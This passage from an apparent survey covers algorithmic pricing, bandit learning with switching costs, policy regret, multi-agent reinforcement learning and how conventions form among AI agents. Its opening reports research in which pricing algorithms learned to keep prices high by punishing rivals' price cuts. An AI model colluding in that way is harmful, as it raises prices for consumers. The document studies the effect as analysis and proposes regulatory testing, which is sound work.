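Algorithms can also learn to keep prices high without anyone choosing a matching rule. In simulations that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, reinforcement-learning algorithms, which repeat what has earned more in the past, learned to charge high prices. They punished a price cut for a limited time, then gradually returned to the high price. Other learning methods lead to competitive prices, and Clark and Ershov describe the theory as unsettled.

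There are at least three possible reasons why prices rise after firms adopt pricing software. The software may react so fast that undercutting is no longer profitable, its owners may revise it so rarely that rivals can rely on it to keep behaving the same way, or it may have learned to collude. Each can produce the pattern in the German data, where stations respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices.

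The German stations probably acquired all three features at once. Their software reacted quickly, and its developers said that most buyers let it run without intervening. It also kept learning from its own sales, so its policy could change without the owner revising it. The data include every price change but not the dates when owners revised the software, and Assad and colleagues couldn't see which program a station used. If neighbouring stations bought the same program, it may have coordinated their prices directly.

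The Melbourne case comes closest to isolating reaction speed, but it concerns what a firm could see and how quickly it could respond, not how often it revised its policy. Musolff's results show that the choice of rule matters, but not how much depends on sellers keeping the rule for a long time. Hillenbrand and colleagues kept the time between revisions the same for everyone, so their experiment can't show the effect of more frequent revisions. Repeating it with some pairs able to revise their rules every five rounds and others only every fifty would test this directly.

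Without such a test, it is hard to know which remedy would work. Slowing down all pricing software would help if fast reactions are the cause, but slowing down only Coles raised prices. More frequent revisions would weaken the commitment in Brown and MacKay's model, but in Lamba and Zhuk's they would only bring the sellers to the high price sooner. For software that has learned to collude, Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test programs in simulated markets before firms use them and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high.

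## Learning algorithms that are charged for each change

Software that learns from its own results, as the German petrol stations' pricing programs did, tries different actions and repeats the ones that work, without starting from a payoff table. Trying a new action means changing what it does, so a charge on every change also applies to the trials it learns from.

### Learning by trial

The standard model of learning by trial and error is the *bandit problem*, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of k actions and sees only that action's payoff. Suppose the supplier's agent can use message format L or R and doesn't know which works better with the manufacturer's software. Each day it sees how well the format it used worked, on a scale from 0 to 1, and learns nothing about the other format.

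The usual measure of success is *regret*, which is how much worse the learner did than the best single action in hindsight:

regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ)

Here uₜ(a) is what action a would have earned in round t, and aₜ is the action the learner picked. If the best format would have earned 700 over 1,000 days and the agent earned 650, its regret is 50. An algorithm has "no regret" if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

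*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews how algorithms achieve this even when the payoffs follow no pattern. Good algorithms choose partly at random, favouring actions that have done well. An algorithm that always picks the action with the best record so far can earn nothing. This happens if the payoffs alternate so that the current leader always earns 0 and the other action earns 1, even though sticking to either action would have earned about T/2 over T rounds.

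A bandit learner also has to correct for not seeing the rewards of the actions it didn't pick. If it picks an action with probability 0.1 and earns 0.5, it divides the reward by the probability and records 5, which makes its estimates right on average. With such methods, regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds, and no method can guarantee slower growth. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000.

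### Holding each choice for a block

Now suppose each change of action subtracts 1 from the learner's payoff, the most it could gain in one round. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, prove that ordinary bandit algorithms can then do very badly. For any algorithm whose regret grows only as √T, some sequence of payoffs makes the number of changes grow almost in proportion to T.

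*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes a simple remedy that works with any bandit algorithm. The learner divides the T rounds into blocks of B rounds, keeps one action throughout each block, and treats the block's average payoff as a single observation.

- The algorithm now makes only T/B choices, so its regret is about √(T/B), measured in blocks. Each block has B rounds, so this comes to B · √(T/B), or √(TB).
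- The learner changes action at most once per block, which costs at most T/B.

The total is about √(TB) + T/B. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, it varies with the length of the block as follows:

| Rounds per block | Regret from slower learning | Cost of changes, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 100,000 | 103,200 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
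| 1,000 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 100,100 |

The total is smallest near B = T^(1/3), where both parts are about T^(2/3). With a million rounds, that means blocks of about 100 rounds and a loss on the order of 10,000, compared with 1,000 when changing carries no penalty.

If each change costs c instead of 1, the same calculation gives blocks c^(2/3) times as long and a loss c^(1/3) times as large, so a cost eight times as high only doubles the loss. If c is below 1/√T, which is 0.001 here, the learner doesn't need blocks.

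A learner needs about 10,000 rounds to bring its average loss down to 1 percent of the highest possible payoff if changes are free, and about a million if each change carries a penalty of 1. An agent that handles thousands of messages a day could reach a million rounds. A company that revises its agent monthly gets only 120 rounds in ten years, so these guarantees are of little use to it, and it would do better to test policies before deploying them.

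### Why no method avoids the penalty

Suppose the payoffs of both formats rise and fall together at random, but one format's payoff is always 0.01 higher. A learner that stays with one format sees only the shared rise and fall, so it can get evidence about which format is better only by switching and comparing the payoffs just before and just after. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) uses this idea to show that the loss must grow as T^(2/3).

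The random movement between the two rounds adds noise to each comparison, so detecting a difference of 0.01 takes roughly 1/0.01², or 10,000, changes. At a charge of 1 per change, the charges total 10,000. A learner that avoids these changes may stay with the worse format and lose 0.01 in each of a million rounds, which also adds up to 10,000.

The payoffs in that proof can drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues keep them inside it with a different random movement, in which each round's level builds on a selected earlier round, not always the previous one. For example, round 180 builds on round 176. The level never drifts far, but a learner that doesn't switch still learns very little. They proved that the loss grows as T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

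This is a worst case. If each format's payoffs varied independently around a fixed average, the learner could try each format for one long stretch and identify the best with at most k − 1 changes. A high switching cost is most harmful when conditions keep shifting for all actions together.

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) settled the remaining logarithmic factor by showing that the exact rate is (T/log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of actions. Simple blocking is therefore slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm also uses blocks, but within each block it usually changes between two actions at a random moment. It then compares average payoffs over 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds on either side of the change. The rounds nearest the change enter every comparison, so they count the most. This weighting helps because the shared movement in payoffs has had the least time to obscure the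 difference between the two actions in those rounds.

The learner also makes "detours". After one randomly chosen round in the block, it may briefly try a newly drawn action, and is more likely to if that round went badly. This offsets a weakness of blocking, which can keep the learner on a poor action for the whole block.

Ignoring constants, the new rate is about 1,700 for a million rounds instead of 10,000. With constants included, however, the new method has a weaker guarantee at this length when there are two actions. Gan's proof guarantees only that the loss stays below about 700,000, while blocking with a standard bandit algorithm guarantees that it stays below about 41,000.

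### When the learner sees what it missed

The penalty exists because a bandit learner has to change its action to learn about the others. A learner with *full feedback* also sees what every other action would have earned. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, an investor follows one financial adviser at a time. If the investor can also read the other advisers' tips, he doesn't need to hire them to find out how good they are.

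With full feedback, the loss grows only as √T even when each change adds 1 to the loss. One way to achieve this is to add a random bonus to each action's total before the first round and then always use the action with the highest total. The learner changes actions only when another action's total becomes the highest. Hartline's analysis implies that, with two actions and a million rounds, the average number of changes is at most about 1,300.

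A company can get close to full feedback by replaying old messages through the other format or running a simulation. Seeing only some of the alternatives may not be enough, because *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* (2019) proves a lower bound, based on the same kind of random movement, for every incomplete pattern of feedback.

The head-start method also assumes that payoffs don't depend on the learner's earlier choices. If a partner reacts to those choices, Hartline prefers to redraw the head starts every round, which could make the learner change strategy often again.

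### When both sides learn

In a game, each agent's payoffs depend on what the other agent does while it learns. If both have low regret, their average play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a set of frequencies for the combinations of actions where neither agent would have done better on average by always playing one fixed action, if the other agent's actions had stayed the same.

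Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do other patterns. In the original message-format game, the companies could both use L on half the days and both use R on the other half. Each would get 3 a day on average. If the other company's choices stayed the same, a company that always used L would get 2, and one that always used R would get 1.5.

*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) gives the speed of the approach. The most that any player could still gain per round by playing one fixed action instead is the largest regret of any player divided by the number of rounds, T. Over a million rounds, this is about 0.001 if changes are free and 0.01 if each costs 1. Learners with full feedback that all use the same specially designed algorithm can do much better. In *Cautious Optimism* (2025), the possible gain shrinks as log T / T, though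 without switching costs.

So costly switching slows the approach to equilibrium, but it doesn't make the outcome cooperative. In Prisoner's Dilemma A, defecting earns at least 1 more per round than cooperating, whatever the partner does. Each round of cooperation therefore adds at least 1 to an agent's regret. An agent with a regret of 10,000 after a million rounds can have cooperated in at most 1 percent of them. If changes are free and the regret is 1,000, the limit is 0.1 percent.

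Agents that reason about the future can cooperate throughout this game if changing has a small cost. Learners with low regret can't, because they judge each action against what the partner actually did and ignore how the partner would have responded to a different action.

In a coordination game, low regret doesn't determine the outcome. Agents can have low regret by always using L, always using R, or dividing the days between them. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) proves a similar result for two competing sellers, showing that for every correlated equilibrium of the kind it studies, some pair of no-regret learners reaches it. Both learners follow a fixed script, and each switches to a standard learning algorithm if the other departs from it.

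*Playing Coopetitive Polymatrix Games with Small Manipulation Cost* (Mahesh, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) shows that a player can influence which outcome no-regret learners reach by paying small amounts to alter their payoffs. A partner that never changes its strategy also has influence because, as Hartline notes, any reasonable learner will eventually find the best reply to it. A supplier whose agent is too expensive to change could therefore draw a learning manufacturer to its own format, even if the manufacturer knew nothing about the supplier's costs.

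### Policy regret: when the partner responds

Ordinary regret treats the partner's actions as fixed, so it is a poor guide when the partner responds to what the agent does. Suppose the supplier's agent plays Prisoner's Dilemma A for 100 days against a copier, which repeats the agent's previous action.

| Supplier's agent | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defects** | 202 | 0 | 98 |
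| **Always cooperates** | 300 | 100 | 0 |

By the ordinary measure, the defector made no mistake, since cooperating on days when the copier defected would have earned nothing. The cooperator appears to have missed 100 by not defecting, but only if the copier's moves are held fixed, and the copier would have stopped cooperating once its partner defected.

*Policy regret*, which Arora and colleagues introduced in 2012 for bandit learners, corrects for this:

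policy regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

The payoff in each round now depends on all the learner's actions so far. The learner's earnings are compared with what it would have earned by using action a from the start, including the effect of the partner's responses to that action.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, construct an opponent against which every learner with low regret by one of the two measures has high regret by the other.

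Whether a learner can achieve low policy regret depends on how long its partner remembers. No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against a partner with unlimited memory. For example, if a partner defects forever after a single defection, a learner that defects once to see what happens permanently loses the partner's cooperation.

If the partner remembers only the last m rounds, blocking works again. After the first m rounds of a block, the partner is responding only to the current action, so the rest of the block shows what that action is really worth. Against the copier, with blocks of 100 days, the learner sees these averages:

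| How the learner experiments | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|
| Picks an action at random each day | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Changes action after each block of 100 days | 2.97 | 2.02 |

The learner that changes daily learns to defect, while the one that changes rarely learns to cooperate. A switching cost can therefore help a learner cooperate with a responsive partner, because it makes the learner keep a strategy long enough to see the partner's response. It doesn't help two learners that both use the same 100-day blocks, because neither responds within a block. Each block is then like a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so defecting appears better for both.

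A switching cost is a form of one-round memory, because the learner's payoff depends on whether it repeats its last action. This is why the T^(2/3) rate applies both to learners with switching costs and to bandit learners whose partners have short memories.

The two measures also conflict less when the partner pursues its own interests instead of working against the learner. Arora and colleagues (2018) prove that if both players use no-regret algorithms whose choices depend little on the last few rounds, both also have low policy regret. The converse doesn't hold. Play with low policy regret can settle on a wider range of outcomes, which they call *policy equilibria*. Low policy regret leaves more room for cooperation than low ordinary regret does, but doesn't guarantee it.

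*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) goes further by comparing the learner with strategies that also respond to earlier play. One of its algorithms can minimise this kind of regret directly if the opponents change their strategies slowly. In experiments, the approach led to more cooperative outcomes in games such as Stag Hunt, a coordination game in which both players must take a risk to reach the best outcome. A partner that changes slowly may therefore help a learner discover how much it can gain by cooperating.

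### Reinforcement learning with few policy changes

In a bandit problem, the learner faces the same choice in every round, but in *reinforcement learning* an action also affects which situation the agent faces next, so a policy has to specify an action for each situation. *Q-learning* estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. Some versions update the policy after every episode (one complete run through the task), which is far too often if each new policy needs testing and approval.

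*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) distinguishes two ways to limit a learner's updates. The learner can schedule them in advance, or decide as it goes along when one is worthwhile.

*Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) takes the second approach. The agent keeps its policy until its new data on some combination of situation and action reaches roughly 1/(H(H + 1)) of all its earlier data on that combination, where H is the number of steps in an episode. With five steps, this is one thirtieth, so an agent that has tried an action 3,000 times in some situation updates after another 100 tries, and one that has tried it 300,000 times waits for another 10,000.

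Each doubling of the data on one combination causes at most about 21 updates, whether the data grow from 1,000 tries to 2,000 or from one million to two million. The number of policy changes therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, T, while regret still grows at nearly the best possible rate, about √T.

The guarantee applies only after a number of steps that grows as S · A · H¹⁰, where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in each episode. With ten situations, two actions and five steps per episode, this is about 195 million steps, before constants and logarithms.

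Q-learning needs so few changes, while a bandit learner with only two actions may need thousands, because the two results assume different environments. Zhang and colleagues assume an environment whose rules stay the same, so old data remain valid. The lower bound for bandits allows payoffs to shift in whatever way is worst for the learner. The presence of another learner makes an agent's environment more like the second case. Zhang and colleagues' version for many agents doesn't deal with this, because its agents pool their data but each acts in a separate environment.

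### Steadier partners, later reactions

When several agents learn at once, each one's environment changes whenever another updates its policy, which researchers call *non-stationarity*. In *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) measure it by δ, the most that the other agents' combined policy changes in one update. Their upper bound on an agent's regret grows with δ^(1/4), so halving the bound requires δ to be a sixteenth as large. They also point out that very small changes make learning slow, so an algorithm has to balance low non-stationarity against learning speed.

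Li and colleagues' method makes updates smaller, whereas a switching cost makes them less frequent. If a company retrains its agent once a year, its partner has a steady environment for a year and then may face a very large change. Li and colleagues also study only agents without conflicting interests, so their results don't show how slower learning affects cheating.

Updating an agent rarely helps its partner, because the partner has more time to learn how the agent behaves, but it also slows the agent's own reactions. Suppose the manufacturer's agent always cooperates and its company revises it every 100 days. If the supplier starts defecting at a random time, the manufacturer responds 50 days later on average. In Prisoner's Dilemma A, responding is worth 2 a day, so the manufacturer loses about 100 through the delay. With revisions every 10 days, it would lose about 10. Each company would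 therefore like its partner to change less often than it does, but they can't both have this.

Slow learners can also misread a partner that changes faster. If the supplier changes its policy every 30 days and the manufacturer compares 100-day averages, each average mixes four or five of the supplier's policies. Longer blocks make the evidence more reliable only if the partner's policy stays the same within each block.

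The same problem appears in theory. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies policy regret when actions also affect future situations. It proves that efficient learning is impossible in general if the opponent's way of responding changes over time. Even if the opponent's way of responding stays the same and its memory is short, learning can take far too long because the learner may have to try every policy separately. Two actions in each of ten situations already give 1,024 policies for a single step. Learning becomes practical if the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies, since the learner can then generalise from the ones it has tried.

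For learners that can update only rarely, the main results cover *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Qiao and Wang (2024), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play under Adaptivity Constraints*, give the example of self-driving cars, which collect data every second but take weeks to receive new software. Their algorithm controls both players during training and updates them after stages of rapidly increasing length. With a million episodes, the first three basic stage lengths are 1,000, about 32,000 and about 178,000 episodes. At each update, the algorithm discards policies that can't be part of an equilibrium. The number of updates hardly grows with the number of episodes, and regret still grows only as the square root of the number of episodes.

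*A General Framework for Sequential Decision-Making under Adaptivity Constraints* (2023) considers zero-sum games in which one player can change strategy only at the end of each batch of episodes, while the other can change after every episode. In the zero-sum model of Tsodikovich and colleagues, there is a charge for each change, but only for one player, and both players know the payoffs from the start.

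There appears to be no comparable result for games in which the players' interests only partly conflict and every learner is charged for its own changes. The manufacturer and the supplier play such a game. In the original message-format game, if both know the payoffs and when the contract ends, a suitable switching cost leads them to the better format. Nobody seems to have proved whether two learners charged for each change would also find that format or would stay with whichever one happened to work first.

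## Populations: how conventions form and persist when switching is costly

Two learning agents that settle on a message format affect only their own companies. If the agents of a hundred companies all deal with one another, the format they settle on becomes a *convention*, one of several possible shared patterns, which each agent keeps because the others do.

Most models of conventions use simpler agents than Lipman and Wang's games do. Each agent looks at what the others are doing now and picks the action that does best against it, without planning ahead or reasoning backward from a last day.

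### Best replies with occasional random changes

Suppose 100 agents meet in random pairs to play the original message-format game, where a match pays each agent 4 on L or 2 on R, and a mismatch pays the R user 1 and the L user 0. If a share x of the agents uses L, an L user gets 4x on average and an R user gets x + 2(1 − x). The advantage of L is therefore

5x − 2

This is positive when x is above 40 percent, the same threshold as for two players. If every agent picks its best reply, a population that starts above the threshold ends up entirely on L, and one that starts below it ends up entirely on R.

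Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, added a small chance that an agent changes its action at random, perhaps because it is experimenting or because a newcomer who doesn't know the convention has replaced it. The population leaves R only if at least 41 of the 100 agents change at random in the same round, and leaves L only if at least 61 do. Both events are rare if random changes are rare, but leaving L is far rarer, so over a very long time the population spends nearly all its rounds on L, wherever it started.

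L wins here because it is risk dominant. Kandori and colleagues proved that this holds for the risk dominant equilibrium in every symmetric two-action game of this kind. If a mismatched R user gets 3 instead of 1, L is better only when more than two thirds of agents use it. It then takes 67 random changes to leave R but only 34 to leave L, so the population spends nearly all its time on R, even though every agent would get more if everyone used L.

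The weakness of this result is how long it can take to apply. If each agent changes at random in 1 percent of rounds, the chance that 41 out of 100 do so in the same round is about 1 in 10⁵⁴. The economist Glenn Ellison made this objection in 1993. Over any realistic period, a large population's starting point may be a better guide to its behavior than the long-run result.

### Adding a switching cost

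*The Evolution of Coordination under Inertia* (Norman, 2003) gives every agent in this model a switching cost, c. An agent changes its action only if the other action would earn it more than c extra in the next round. With c at 0.5, no agent switches while 5x − 2 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so any mix with 30 to 50 percent of agents on L stays as it is.

The comparison covers a single round because these agents don't look further ahead. For a company with a switching cost of ε and a horizon of s days, c is ε/s, so a switching cost of 30 and a horizon of 60 days give the c of 0.5 used here.

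A lasting mix of formats is unusual in this kind of model. Without a switching cost, a population with 41 percent of its agents on L moves to L, and one with 39 percent moves to R. With the cost, the two formats can coexist for a long time because the agents have too little to gain from switching.

The next table shows how the switching cost affects a population of 100 agents. It treats each agent's own choice as too small to matter. The last two columns give the number of agents that must change at random in the same round before the population stops returning to its convention.

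| Switching cost c | Frozen mixes (share on L) | Changes needed to leave R | Changes needed to leave L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 41 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 30 to 50 percent | 30 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 to 60 percent | 20 | 40 |
| 2.5 | 0 to 90 percent | 1 | 10 |
| Above 3 | All | 1 | 1 |

Both conventions become easier to disturb as the cost rises, but R remains easier to leave until c reaches 3. Norman proved that the risk-dominant convention therefore still prevails in the long run, unless the cost exceeds the most an agent could gain in one round by changing. Above that level, agents change only at random, and the model no longer favours any mix over another. At lower costs, the frozen mixes don't prevail in the long run, because a few random changes are enough to move the population out of them.

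### Why the wait can become shorter

A switching cost can, surprisingly, make it easier for a population to start leaving a convention. In the row for c = 0.5, a population on R needs only 30 simultaneous random changes to start leaving, compared with 41 when changing is free. After those 30 changes, the population stays at a frozen mix. Further changes can then come one at a time, however far apart, until 51 agents use L and the rest follow.

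The population can also return to R, and does so if 29 or fewer agents are left on L. But when 30 percent use L, R users still outnumber L users, so the next random change is more likely to add an L user than to remove one. If random changes come one at a time, a population that has reached 30 percent goes on to adopt L about 55 percent of the time.

*Rapid Evolution under Inertia* (Norman, 2007) explains the effect with an example from Ellison. A mouse would almost never turn into a bat if it needed ten mutations at once, but it might do so fairly quickly if every intermediate animal could survive. The frozen mixes correspond to the intermediate animals, because a population can stay at each one on its way to a new convention.

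In small groups, a switching cost greatly shortens the average wait to get from R to L. With ten agents and a 1 percent chance of random change, the wait is about 42 million rounds with no switching cost and about 22,000 with a cost of 1. If the agents play once a day, the wait falls from about 115,000 years to 60. With 100 agents and a cost of 0.5, the chance of the first step in any round rises from 1 in 10⁵⁴ to about 1 in 10³⁵, which makes no practical difference.

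These calculations assume that the switching cost doesn't affect how often agents change at random. That is doubtful if the random changes are experiments, because agents will probably experiment less when switching is costly, as Romero and Rosokha's students did. In the example with 100 agents, the cost speeds up the first step only if the rate of random changes, originally 1 percent, stays above about 0.23 percent.

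Norman studied this problem by letting each agent's switching cost vary at random from round to round. Occasionally the cost is negative, meaning the agent likes to change for its own sake, and these draws replace the unexplained random changes. The risk dominant convention still wins for many common cost distributions, including the normal distribution. But a higher average cost now makes every step against the current convention less likely. If only one agent can revise at a time, the wait for the convention to change gets longer. If all can revise at once, a small average cost still shortens the wait in a large enough population, but a higher one may not.

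The published version, *Rapid evolution under inertia* (Norman, 2009), states the result on faster convergence for a fixed rate of random change. *Skew-Symmetry under Simultaneous Revisions* (2009) extends the selection of the risk dominant convention to populations where all agents can revise at once. The finding that this convention is selected is therefore better supported than the finding that the population reaches it sooner.

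### When the cost does change the winner

The long-run result requires the cost to be the same in both directions. Norman notes that an inferior standard could win if switching to the better one were expensive and switching back were free. In the message-format game, suppose moving from R to L costs 1.5 and moving back costs nothing, perhaps because every company has kept a tested version of its old software. Mixes with 40 to 70 percent on L are then frozen. A population on R needs 40 simultaneous random changes to leave, but one on L needs only 30, so R wins in the long run. The same is true for any one-way cost above 1.

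Norman is cautious about this case, because a company presumably pays to learn a new technology only once, while the long-run argument depends on the population moving back and forth many times. The objection is weaker for AI agents if each new model has to be tested before it can use L.

Norman proved the shorter wait for games with any number of actions in which a mismatch earns nothing, but it can fail in other games with more than two actions. One of his examples has three formats, here called A, B and C. Two agents with the same format get 1 each. In a mismatch, A gets 0.9 against B, B gets 0.9 against C, C gets 0.9 against A, and the other agent gets nothing.

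Suppose 30 percent of agents use A, 30 percent use B and 40 percent use C. The average payoffs are 0.57 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.67 for C. If switching is free, everyone moves to C. If it costs 0.05, the A users move to C but the B users stay, because they would gain only 0.01. Now 30 percent use B and 70 percent use C, so B users earn 0.93, C users earn 0.70, and the C users move to B. The small switching cost changes the convention from C to B because it keeps the B users in place while the A users move.

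In games where each action beats one other, such as rock-paper-scissors, agents can keep switching actions in a cycle without settling on a convention. *Cycles versus equilibrium in evolutionary games* (2010) finds that high switching costs lead to a stable mix of actions in these games.

The agents' attitude to risk can matter more than an equal switching cost. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace an agent's average payoff with

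(1/β) · log E[exp(β · payoff)]

where E stands for the average over possible partners. A positive β gives extra weight to high payoffs, so the agent seeks risk, and a negative β makes it cautious. In the version of the message-format game where a mismatched R user gets 3, ordinary agents prefer L only if more than 67 percent of the others use it. With β at 0.5, the threshold is 37 percent, so L wins in the long run instead of R. The change happens at a β of about 0.28. There is no switching cost in this model, but it suggests that two populations of AI agents with the same payoffs could end up with different conventions because their underlying models treat risk differently.

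### Agents that deal only with their neighbours

So far, every agent has been equally likely to meet every other. A company's agents usually deal with a few regular partners, which changes how a convention spreads.

*Local Interactions under Switching Costs* (Jiang and Weidenholzer, 2016) places the agents on a circle, where each one interacts only with its nearest neighbours. Suppose each agent has two neighbours and switching is free. If two adjacent agents switch to L at random, the R user next to them has one neighbour on L and one on R. L is worth 0.5 more against that mix, so the R user switches too, then the next one, and so on around the circle. Two random switches are enough to convert a population of any size.

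A switching cost above 0.5 stops this spread, because the R user at the edge no longer gains enough by switching. Neighboring groups of L and R users can then coexist indefinitely, and L spreads further only through more random changes. Two adjacent R users on a circle of L users can persist in the same way. It therefore takes two random changes to break either convention, and neither has an advantage in the long run.

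The next table applies Jiang and Weidenholzer's conditions to the message-format game. It shows which conventions a large population uses for a substantial part of the time in the long run.

| Switching cost c | Two neighbours | Four neighbours | Six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | L | L | L |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | L and R | L and R | L |
| 0.75 to 1.75 | L and R | L | L |
| 1.75 to 2 | L and R | L and R | L |
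| 2 to 3 | L | L | L |
| Above 3 | Both, and every mix | Both, and every mix | Both, and every mix |

The worse format can therefore survive at moderate costs and disappear again at higher ones. This happens because the number of random changes needed to break a convention must be a whole number. With four neighbours and a cost of 0.6, breaking either convention takes three random changes. At a cost of 1, breaking the L convention still takes three, but breaking the R convention takes only two. The exact bands in the table are unlikely to appear in a real network, where agents have different costs and different numbers of partners.

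The more reliable lesson is that the effect of a switching cost depends on how many partners an agent has. With many partners, Jiang and Weidenholzer's results agree with Norman's. With few, a moderate switching cost can make the worse convention persist. If the worse convention is risk-dominant, the cost can instead help the better one persist.

### Reluctance to change and cooperation in networks

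Agents that pick the best reply always defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so models of cooperation in networks usually assume that agents copy successful neighbours instead. Cooperators can then do well in clusters, where they mostly interact with each other.

*Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection* (Wang and Szolnoki, 2023) places agents on a square grid, each with four neighbours. Every agent belongs to five groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour. A cooperator contributes to each group's fund. The fund grows by a factor of r, and all five members share it equally. An agent gets back r/5 of its contribution, so it loses money by contributing whenever r is below 5.

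At each step, a randomly chosen agent either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, and agents with higher payoffs are slightly more likely to be the ones copied. An inertia parameter makes the agent favour its own strategy, whatever that strategy earns. On a very large grid, Wang and Szolnoki's condition gives these results:

- If the agent always copies a neighbour, selection favours cooperation when r is above about 3.57.
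- If the agent gives its own strategy the same weight as a neighbour's, r has to be above about 3.95.
- As the agent becomes extremely reluctant to change, the threshold approaches 5, where contributing pays for itself and there is no dilemma left.

Wang and Szolnoki attribute this to the slower growth of clusters.

Wang, Zhu and Szolnoki (2023), in *The conflict between self-interaction and updating passivity in the evolution of cooperation*, find the same harm in a game between pairs. A cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a benefit, and the question is how many times larger than the cost the benefit must be for selection to favour cooperation. They also let an agent interact partly with its own strategy, which helps cooperators because they then receive some of their own generosity. On a very large grid with four neighbours, their formula gives:

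| Weight on keeping one's own strategy | Weight on interacting with oneself | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

When the two weights are equal, self-interaction has the stronger effect. If the weight on keeping one's own strategy stays at three times the other weight, increasing both first lowers cooperation and then raises it. Wang and colleagues justify self-interaction by noting that in biology, offspring live close to their parents. Copies of one AI agent that interact with each other would be a similar case.

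Wang and Szolnoki, however, cite earlier simulations in which a suitable amount of inertia, or reluctance to change, promoted cooperation on various networks. Those studies assumed *strong selection*, where payoffs largely determine whom an agent copies. The two 2023 papers assume *weak selection*, where payoffs have only a slight influence and most copying is close to random. The update rule also matters, as the three thresholds above show.

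Whether strong or weak selection better describes AI agents depends on how their owners revise them. A company that carefully measures its agent's earnings and copies the most profitable policy it can find is closer to strong selection. One that follows fashion or accepts its software provider's default is closer to weak selection. The reluctance to switch in either case is not quite the same as a switching cost, because an agent with inertia may turn down even a very large gain, while an agent with a switching cost accepts any gain larger than that cost.

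### When the past affects payoffs

A population can also be slow to change even when switching costs nothing. In *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025), agents can change actions at no cost, but an action's payoff depends on how many agents chose it in the previous round. A new message format might work like this if software makers add support for it only after they see people using it.

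Suppose the new format gives a payoff equal to its quality, θ, plus the share of agents who used it in the previous round, while the old format always gives 1. The agents don't know θ or the share exactly, so each infers what the others have probably done from its own noisy information about θ. When θ is 0.4, the old format is risk dominant, because the new one would give only 0.9 if half the agents had used it. But if 75 percent happen to start with the new format, it gives 1.15 in the next round.

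Whether the new format lasts depends on how fast the agents learn. An agent uses it if its estimate of the quality is above a cutoff, m, which changes from round to round as follows:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + √(ηₜ₋₁² + ηₜ²) · Φ⁻¹(1 − mₜ)

Here ηₜ is the agents' remaining uncertainty about the quality, measured as a standard deviation, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which is positive as long as m is below 0.5. The cutoff rises from 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 towards 0.5, in steps that shrink as the agents become more certain. When it passes 0.4, agents with accurate estimates abandon the new format.

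If each agent gets one equally accurate piece of information per round, its uncertainty η after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. The cutoff rises in smaller and smaller steps, but they still add up to enough to reach 0.5, and the population returns to the old format. If each agent instead meets a random partner every round and the two pool all they know, the precision of their estimates (1/η²) doubles each time. The steps then shrink so fast that the cutoff can stop below 0.4 if the first information was accurate enough, in which case the new format survives because of its early lead.

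Koh and colleagues prove that if precision grows more slowly than the square of time, the risk dominant action always prevails in the end. If it grows faster than that, the starting point affects the outcome for some values of θ. Precision might grow at this faster rate among AI agents that share everything they learn, which would make the effects of early accidents last longer, though agents that all learned from the same data would gain less from pooling it.

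The return to the risk-dominant action can also be abrupt. When agents have precise information, nearly all of them may keep the other action for a long time and then abandon it almost at once. A convention can therefore collapse suddenly without any recent change in the payoffs.

Koh and colleagues describe their model as the conceptual opposite of models in which agents find it hard to switch. An agent that can't easily switch has to predict what others will do while it is stuck with its choice, whereas an agent in their model has to work out what others have already done. Making retraining easier would reduce the first problem but not the second.

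### Agents that change together

Norman's long waits arise because agents make random changes independently, so 30 or 41 of them rarely change in the same round. That assumption of independence is doubtful for AI agents, since many companies use the same few models. An update to one model could change the behaviour of all the agents that run on it, even if nobody intended it to affect their choice of format.

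Suppose all 100 agents use R, and an update makes one provider's model prefer L. The result depends on how many agents run on that model:

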